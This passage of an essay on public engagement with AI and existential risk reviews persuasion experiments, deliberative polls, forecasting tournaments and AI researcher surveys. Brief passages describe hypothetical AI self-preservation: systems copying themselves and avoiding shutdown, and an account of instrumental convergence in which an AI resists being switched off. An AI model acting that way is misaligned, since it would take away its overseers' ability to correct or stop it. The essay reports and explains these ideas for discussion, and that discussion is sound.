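The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets change more minds, since over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. But the items also differed in content. One Fox item was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, a less alarming subject than AI going rogue. Longer articles also seemed to work better than short ones, though the Observatory wanted more data before concluding this firmly.

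A short argument alone has less effect. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments and answered again. In the main poll, 65% gave the same answer as before, 20% gave a higher answer and 15% a lower one. The average rose by 1.3 percentage points.

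Two details from these polls make even that small rise hard to interpret. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, and it did more to raise estimates than two of the real arguments. In a smaller first poll, counterarguments appeared below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. Many of these people seem to have been reacting to what they had just read rather than revising a long-held belief.

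People's estimates also depend heavily on the format of the question. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people gave odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, a result highlighted by readers of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A rise of a few percentage points after reading an article is tiny by comparison.

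Specialists may be no easier to persuade than the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading articles on AI safety, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

### A reminder about the future

People's beliefs about how bad extinction would be may be easier to change than their beliefs about how likely it is. Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of their question about a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. The table shows how many of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order thought extinction was uniquely bad. The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford. The study used only two of the versions with the students.

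| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors go on to a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The reminder, only a few sentences long, roughly doubled the share in both countries. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally think about the deaths and neglect the future that would be lost. The zebra result fits this, since people presumably feel less for the individual animals and so pay more attention to the loss of the species.

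But participants read in bold type which consequences to consider, so some may have taken the reminder as a hint about the right answer. Even after reading it, half of the British participants did not find extinction uniquely bad. The version with the wonderful future also gave people new facts, describing a world without war, crime or depression. Americans in an earlier part of the research expected the future to be only about as good as the present, so the 77% shows what people think about an imaginary future, not what they would conclude about the real one after more thought.

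People who did better on a test of whether they question intuitive answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Careful thought may lead people to that view, or people who do well on such tests may differ in other ways, such as having read more philosophy.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The talk took about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The event lasted about an hour, three times as long as the average American adult is estimated to spend on AI risk in a year.

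*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event. The mean estimate rose by six points, from about 51% to 57%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

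| Had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The "20%" of experts who lowered their estimates were two people, so the last row means little by itself. The other rows show more clearly that newcomers changed their estimates most. They had the most to learn, and people who knew the arguments had presumably taken them into account already. Newcomers may also have had weaker opinions, and a good speaker on the other side might have moved them just as far the other way.

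Average confidence also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, with the largest rise among newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that people had really changed their beliefs. But an hour with a fluent speaker can make people feel more confident about a subject whether or not the arguments are sound.

People who came to a weekday evening talk on why AI will kill everyone were likely to be interested already. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The before-and-after comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people who came, including 40 who answered only the first survey. If some of those 40 left early because they were unconvinced, the true average change was smaller. The study had no control group or later survey, and the speaker was one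 of its two authors.

### Several days with AI

People who spend days discussing AI don't necessarily discuss existential risk. In early 2024, 60 Belgians met on three weekends to discuss the future of AI in Europe. Missions Publiques, which runs citizen consultations, reports their average answers at the start and end, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Statement | Before | After |
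|---|---|---|
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Worry fell by more than half a point on the Belgian panel, while an evening at Harvard raised people's estimates of the risk. The most likely reason is that the two groups saw different things. The Belgian panel opened with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in fields such as health and defence, then covered themes such as work, education and the climate, but not loss of control over AI. There is no reason to expect an hour hearing about extinction to change people's minds in the same direction as an hour watching a medical demonstration, even though both are time spent on AI.

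People who choose their own subjects for discussion may not choose extinction. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes four days of discussion among 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The members came from a group of 734 people who had answered a survey beforehand, 63% of whom were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly settled on five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human creations, and responsible practices. Its members asked for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves, but they seem to have given most of their attention to more everyday matters.

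Neither meeting had a control group, but deliberative polls often do. These polls follow a fairly fixed procedure. A sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers again, while a control group answers the questionnaires without taking part in the rest. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) used this procedure to poll people about AI chatbots. Some opinions changed substantially after the discussion, and others did not change.

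The lab's later events covered different kinds of AI:

- For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 Americans discussed algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care, with 273 others as a control group.
- For *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. They preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial ones with safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action first.

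None of these events was about human extinction, so they show only how discussion affects opinions about AI in general. Without a control group, it is also easy to credit the discussion with changes it did not cause. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of several deliberative polls, found that opinions in the control groups consistently moved closer together, although their members had not taken part in any discussion. This kind of error is more of a concern for the Belgian panel, which lasted about two months, than for the Harvard talk, since little else is likely to change an audience's mind within an hour.

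The same analysis covered discussions in 116 groups with 617 members. Groups tended to move towards positions that members had voiced support for, especially when the speakers justified them well. They did not move further when the arguments were new. If that holds for existential risk, people who already know the main arguments could still gain something from hearing them better justified.

### Months of argument

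The longest exposure was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some experts on the various risks and others "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the risks, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other, and could earn money for doing so.

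Few of the experts and superforecasters changed their minds, even among the most active. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Several participants later blamed the format. They mostly wrote comments to people they knew only by username, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the details were forgotten. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament may therefore have involved much less real argument than you would expect from its length.

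A second project dealt with most of these complaints. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, writing and talking, partly by video call. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, which would take the average American adult 240 years at 20 minutes a year. The median worried participant put in 31 hours.

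At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said these changes were unrelated to the arguments they had heard.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They disagreed about how quickly the world can change and how far to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. The sceptics said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, for example if testers found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The groups were also closer than the headline figures suggest. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

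Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were obviously wrong to stick to their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 of the tournament's questions that had been settled by mid-2025. But those questions were about the near term, and doing well on them may be weak evidence of who is right about extinction.

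These people had firm opinions, and many had years of relevant experience, so we can learn little from them about how 80 hours would affect someone who had never thought about the subject. At Harvard, too, the people who knew the arguments best changed least.

### Did study make them worried, or worry make them study?

People who have spent years on existential risk tend to be very worried about it. That could be because studying it persuaded them, or because only people who found the idea convincing kept studying it. Schubert and colleagues also surveyed 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media groups. When asked the plain version of the question, 86% of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 23% of the British public.

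The gap doesn't show that studying the subject changes people's views, because these people had joined groups devoted to it, only 14% of them were women, and nobody knows what they thought before they joined. But a reminder a few sentences long closed over two-fifths of the gap among the British public, so having thought about the long-term future probably explains some of it.

Selection also affects studies that start with a random list of names. Of 16,200 Belgians invited to the citizens' panel, 7% signed up, and the 60 chosen already rated their interest in AI at 4.2 out of 5. In Switzerland, 177 of the 734 people who answered the survey were willing to spend four days over two weekends discussing AI. They were more likely than the rest to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers corrected for education when they picked the final 40, but they could not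 correct for whatever made people want to take part.

About 42% of the experts in the forecasting tournament had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement treats existential risk as one of its main causes, so the experts' higher estimates may reflect the circles they came from as well as what they knew.

Two findings suggest that studying a danger and worrying about it are less closely linked than people often assume. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of European rules on AI, but support for regulation depended more on trust and on how risky people thought AI was. Before the Harvard talk, attendees who had read a great deal about AI risk gave roughly the same estimates as those who had read little. But people who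 came knowing little were probably already worried, which could hide a real effect of reading.

### From belief to action

Most of these studies measured only opinions. Hoes and Gilardi did measure whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their main article doesn't report the result. The Observatory acknowledged that it had no data on behaviour. Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested messages about jobs, children and extinction, had none either. After the Harvard talk, 96% of those surveyed agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, but nobody counted how many acted on that view in the following week.

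The best evidence on how long an effect lasts still comes from the 1983 film *The Day After*, which kept people thinking about nuclear war for only a few weeks.

Action may be too rare for studies of this size to detect. About one person contacted a lawmaker for every 670 subscribers to the YouTube channels that worked with ControlAI. At that rate, an audience of 180 would include less than one such person on average. If Hoes and Gilardi's four groups were equal in size, about 2,700 people read the existential warnings, and about four of them would have contacted a lawmaker.

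## What would it take to engage better than most people?

If "better" just means more time, it would take very little. Most American adults probably set aside no time for existential risk in a given year, so deliberately reading one article may be enough to pass the median. Ten hours a year on AI risk would probably put someone ahead of at least 97% of adults, though it is only about 0.6% of a researcher's working year. It is much harder to say what it would take to know more than most people, or to do more to reduce the danger.

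### Passing the median person

Deliberate time is time that someone chooses to spend on these risks, for example by opening an article about nuclear winter or watching a documentary about pandemics. A headline in the evening news or a passing thought doesn't count. If more than half of adults spend no deliberate time on these risks in a year, the median is zero, and anyone who spends any is above it.

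No survey has tested whether that condition holds, but the indirect evidence mostly supports it. In the middle estimate of Americans' time, one adult in ten watches, listens to or reads something about the risks in a year, and in the high estimate a quarter do. These shares are guesses, but the condition would fail only if the true shares were much higher. In a month of web browsing that Pew recorded, only one person in ten made any search related to AI.

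Climate change is the main reason to doubt that most adults spend no deliberate time on catastrophic risks. Nearly three-quarters of Americans think about global warming at least a few times a year, and many of them must sometimes click on an article about it. If reading about whether warming made a local flood worse counts as time spent on catastrophic risk, more than half of adults might spend some. Taking AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics separately, most adults very likely spend no deliberate time on each. It is only somewhat more likely than not that most spend none on all the risks together, including climate change.

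Counting headlines and passing thoughts raises the median person's total to perhaps 30–60 minutes a year, so someone who never sees the news would need about an hour of reading to catch up.

### How many people get how far

The table gives rough shares of American adults for AI, the risk with the most data.

| What the person has done | Estimated share of US adults | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heard that AI might threaten humanity | 30–95% | Surveys of related questions |
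| Watched or read something long about it in the past year | 1–15% | One video's audience, otherwise a guess |
| Written to a representative about AI | 0.006–0.05% (1 in 18,000 to 1 in 2,000) | Campaign groups' counts |
| Marched against AI in 2026 | 0.0002% (1 in 400,000) | Highest counts for three marches in San Francisco |
| Works on severe risks from AI | 0.0002–0.001% (1 in 500,000 to 1 in 100,000) | 1,100 to 5,000 workers worldwide, assuming half are American |

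The first range is wide because pollsters seldom ask whether people have heard of this particular danger. Pew Research Center found that 96% of adults have heard at least a little about AI, which sets an upper limit. In the Existential Risk Observatory's latest survey, 34% of American respondents named AI without prompting among three likely causes of extinction, up from 24% in the previous survey. The share who have heard of the danger is probably well above 34%.

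For the second row, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027* video has 8.9 million views. If a third of those views each came from a different American adult, the video reached about 1% of American adults. The average view lasted only nine minutes, but other videos, podcasts and books add to the total.

At least twenty times as many adults have watched something long about AI as have written to a representative about it. Sending one email therefore puts a person ahead of more than 99.9% of adults in political action on AI, even if they wrote it in two minutes and had read nothing beforehand.

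The last two rows also show that the most demanding form of engagement, working on AI risk, isn't necessarily the rarest. More Americans may do that than have marched against AI this year, though the table leaves out any protests outside San Francisco.

### Ten hours a year

Someone who spends ten hours a year reading and watching things about AI risk spends about 12 minutes a week on it. That is 30 times the middle estimate for the average adult, which is 20 minutes a year.

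The average also limits how many other people can spend that long. If one adult in 30 spent ten hours (600 minutes) and everyone else spent none, the average would already be 20 minutes. This person therefore spends more time than at least 29 in 30 adults.

The real share is probably smaller, because the other 29 don't all spend zero time. If the people who spend more than ten hours averaged 20 hours and accounted for half of all the time spent on AI risk, they would be about 0.8% of adults.

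The limit depends on the estimate of the average:

| Average time on AI risk per adult | Largest possible share who spend ten hours or more |
|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes a year (low) | 0.25% |
| 20 minutes (middle) | 3.3% |
| 164 minutes (high) | 27% |

So even in the high case, ten hours beats nearly three-quarters of adults.

Ten hours spread over all existential and global catastrophic risks is less unusual. If adults average 107 minutes, the middle estimate, up to 18% of them could spend ten hours or more. In the high estimate, the average is almost 15 hours, so ten hours would be below average. Someone who followed the news for an hour a day, with 3% of it about these risks, would reach 11 hours a year without looking for the subject.

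Ten hours is very little compared with the time a professional spends. A researcher who starts work on a Monday morning passes ten hours on Tuesday, and someone who spent ten hours a year would need 180 years to match one year of the researcher's work.

### Time, knowledge, action and results

A person's rank can change completely with the yardstick.

| Yardstick | What would probably pass the median adult | What would probably pass 99% |
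|---|---|---|
| Deliberate time on AI risk | A few minutes a year | Roughly ten hours a year |
| Accurate knowledge | A sound grasp of the basic argument and one good objection | Unknown |
| Political action on AI risk | One email | One email |
| Results | Unknown | Unknown |

**Knowledge** is hard to rank because nobody seems to have given the public a proper test on existential risk. The closest evidence is about AI in general. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 46.6% of Americans had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up, and 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them.

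The second statement is ambiguous. Someone might agree because people build and instruct these systems, which is true. But someone who takes it to mean that an AI system never does anything its developers didn't want has missed the starting point of most arguments about losing control of AI. If many of the 41.5% meant that, a person who spent an hour with a good introduction could engage better than a large part of the public.

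More hours don't guarantee more relevant knowledge. The 60 Belgians who spent three weekends discussing AI must have ranked near the top of their country for time spent on AI, but their programme did not cover loss of control. A person could also spend 50 hours on podcasts that all make the same case and never hear a good argument against it.

**Results** matter most and are the hardest to measure. Most people's effect on the chance of a catastrophe must be so close to zero that ranking them would be meaningless. Some effects may be negative, such as when someone spreads a false claim that makes a real danger look silly. Luck also affects results, so a better result doesn't necessarily mean that someone engaged better. A researcher may work for three years on a method that fails, while somebody else mentions the subject once at dinner to a friend who later writes an important law.

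### Compared with whom?

How a person's engagement ranks depends on the group they are compared with. Someone who had already heard a moderate amount about the arguments before the Harvard talk described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was probably well ahead of most Americans, but behind almost half of the people surveyed at the talk.

Many AI researchers have not thought much about existential risk, so working on AI doesn't guarantee having thought about it more than the public has. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

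It is less clear how many had given it a fair amount of thought. The paper lists 1,113 people who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" and 621 who answered "a little" or "very little". In the same table, 71% of the first group saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task. But another table puts that group's median estimate at 5%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the counts may be wrong too.

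For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and tested their familiarity with specific ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their final goal is. An AI system designed to cure a disease and one designed to win at chess would both do worse if somebody switched them off, and both could benefit from more computing power. A capable enough system might therefore resist being switched off even if nobody had told it to value its own survival.

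According to the results section, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, so the abstract is mistaken in saying that only 21% had. A third of the experts had either never heard of or only heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests.

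These results need some caution. Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, and they may have been more interested in safety than the rest. People can also have an idea without knowing the term for it. For example, 51% of the experts agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. And 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning, so some experts don't know the vocabulary of their own field either.

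For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger survey in the summer of 2024, asking researchers the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control made up 4.0% of answers, and existential risk 3.4%.

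Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most researchers were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. Karanam did most of the sorting into categories, and the conclusion seems right, though limited. All the categories that could plausibly involve loss of control, including advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety, add up to at most 12%.

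But the question allowed only one worry, so a researcher who put extinction second would not appear in the 3.4%. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), by contrast, researchers read a short argument that AI systems might pursue goals that differ from ours, and 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Only 31% thought that working on it was more valuable than working on other AI problems.

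The wording probably accounts for much of the gap between 3.4% and 54%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. Self-selection could distort either survey, because Grace and colleagues got answers from only 15% of the people they reached, and O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from about 4% of those they invited. Both surveys are more than two years old, and researchers' views may have changed a good deal since.

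Someone who spent ten hours reading carefully about AI risk could therefore know the main arguments better than many AI researchers do. The researchers would still know far more about how AI systems work, which helps in judging whether the arguments are sound. Someone who spent ten hours a year on the subject would rank last, or close to it, among people who work on AI safety full-time.

### Why people may misjudge their own rank

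People are often bad at judging how they compare with others. Most people tend to rate themselves above average, particularly on qualities they are proud of, which is called the better-than-average effect. In a classic study, 88% of American students and 77% of Swedish students thought they were safer than the average driver.

Magnus Bergquist of the University of Gothenburg tested this on environmental behaviour in *Most People Think They Are More Pro-Environmental than Others* (2020). In the first experiment, a majority of participants reported being more pro-environmental than other people. The participants came from Sweden, Britain, the United States and India, according to Envirotech Online's *Most of Us Overestimate How Environmentally-Friendly We Are* (2020), so the effect is probably not limited to one country.

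No more than half of people can be above the median, but a majority can be above the mean if a few people score very low. It is unlikely that most people spend more than the mean amount of time on existential risk, because a few enthusiasts raise the mean.

In a larger study, *Overestimating One's 'Green' Behavior*, Leviston and Uren (2020) asked 5,219 Australians which of 21 actions they took to help reduce greenhouse gas emissions, then how they compared with the average Australian. About 42% thought they did more than average, and only 6% thought they did less. Even among those who reported fewer actions than the median participant, 27% thought they did more than average and fewer than 10% thought they did less.

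Leviston and Uren classed 57% of participants as overestimating their rank, but that figure is partly a product of their method. They divided people into five roughly equal groups by number of actions, so only about a fifth could be right to say they did "about the same" as the average, but 52% gave that answer. Someone slightly below the middle who modestly gave it could therefore count as overestimating. The same rule made some people above the middle count as underestimating, yet only 21.5% of participants were classed that way, so people did tend to flatter themselves, though less than the 57% figure implies.

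Two common explanations for why people rate themselves above average are that they like to think well of themselves and that they know much more about their own behaviour than about anyone else's. The second can lead to a fairly reasonable mistake. A woman who read three articles about AI risk last year remembers all three, but she has no idea what her neighbours read. Scientific American's *Most People Consider Themselves to Be Morally Superior* describes research by Tappin and McKay, who argue that some of the effect is rational for this reason. They found people's judgements least rational for moral traits such as honesty.

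The effect may not apply to existential risk. Bergquist's participants overestimated themselves more on things they did often, according to the radio programme Earth Wise, and few people do anything about existential risk often. People may even rank themselves too low. Respondents to Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll typically overestimated how many other Americans thought extinction from AI was likely, and people who overestimate others' worry may also overestimate how much time others spend on the subject.

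A written list of what someone read, watched and did over the past year is a better guide to their real rank than their general impression.

### Is it enough to beat most people?

Because the bar is low, almost anyone can participate usefully. Someone who feels that only a genius or a billionaire could make a difference may be encouraged to learn how few people have done anything.

Each extra person can also count for more when few others take part. About 15,000 Americans have contacted Congress with ControlAI's tools, an average of about 34 for each of the 435 House members. One more person would raise the number in an average district by about 3%, while one more voter would raise turnout there by a tiny fraction of a percent. One more similar letter may make no difference to a politician, but a small number of people could plausibly get a subject noticed.

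The argument against this standard is that doing better than most people means very little when most people do nothing. A pupil who scores 5% in an exam that everyone else skipped is top of the class but hasn't learned the subject. Somebody who reads one article a year may do more than the median adult and still not know which candidate has the better policy on the risk, or that an election could affect it at all.

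Another problem with a relative standard is that it shifts with public attention. Spending ten hours a year on pandemics would have been exceptional in 2018 but far below average in April 2020, when attention to Covid-19 peaked. The standard is lowest when the public is neglecting a danger, which may be when extra effort is most needed. A person can also fall in the ranking without doing any less, because a frightening event has made everyone else pay attention.

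Feeling above average might even make people do less. In the Australian study, those who overestimated their rank felt less guilt about climate change and less moral duty to act on it. Leviston and Uren suggest that a flattering comparison may help people feel less threatened and less responsible. But they surveyed people only once, so it could equally be that people who felt little duty had less reason to examine their own behaviour. Telling people how little others do could also lead them to do less, since people tend to follow what they think is normal.

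An absolute standard avoids these problems because it sets what a person ought to do regardless of what others do. One way to set it is to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. If every American adult gave ten hours a year, the total would be 2.7 billion hours, equal to the work of about 1.5 million full-time workers. Even that might not be enough, because an hour of the public's reading can't replace an hour of research, so hours alone make a poor absolute standard too.

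It makes more sense to set the standard by what the time is for, which for most people is supporting and checking on the specialists. For a person with no special skills, ten hours a year could cover:

- six hours on one serious book or its equivalent, including the best arguments against it
- two hours on what candidates or parties would do about the risk
- an hour on writing to a representative about a specific decision
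- an hour on talking it over with people who disagree

These amounts are illustrative, and the first item would not need repeating in full every year. Someone who did all four would know more and be more useful to other people than someone who spent the same ten hours on alarming headlines, though both would rank the same for time spent.

Absolute standards have their own weaknesses. Nobody can show that ten hours is the right number rather than three or thirty. A nurse with two jobs and small children can't be expected to give as much as a retired engineer, and someone with relevant skills or a lot of money could do far more than either. A demanding standard may also put people off entirely, and someone who gives up after failing to meet it does less good than someone who sends one email a year.

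Which standard is more useful depends partly on how much good the first few hours do. When writing to a politician, the first few minutes may be the most valuable, but a beginner in research may need hundreds of hours to produce anything that others can use. Someone who only wants to be a responsible citizen can therefore do most of what matters in a few well-chosen hours. For people who hope to solve part of the problem, the right standard is what the work requires, however little time the median adult spends.
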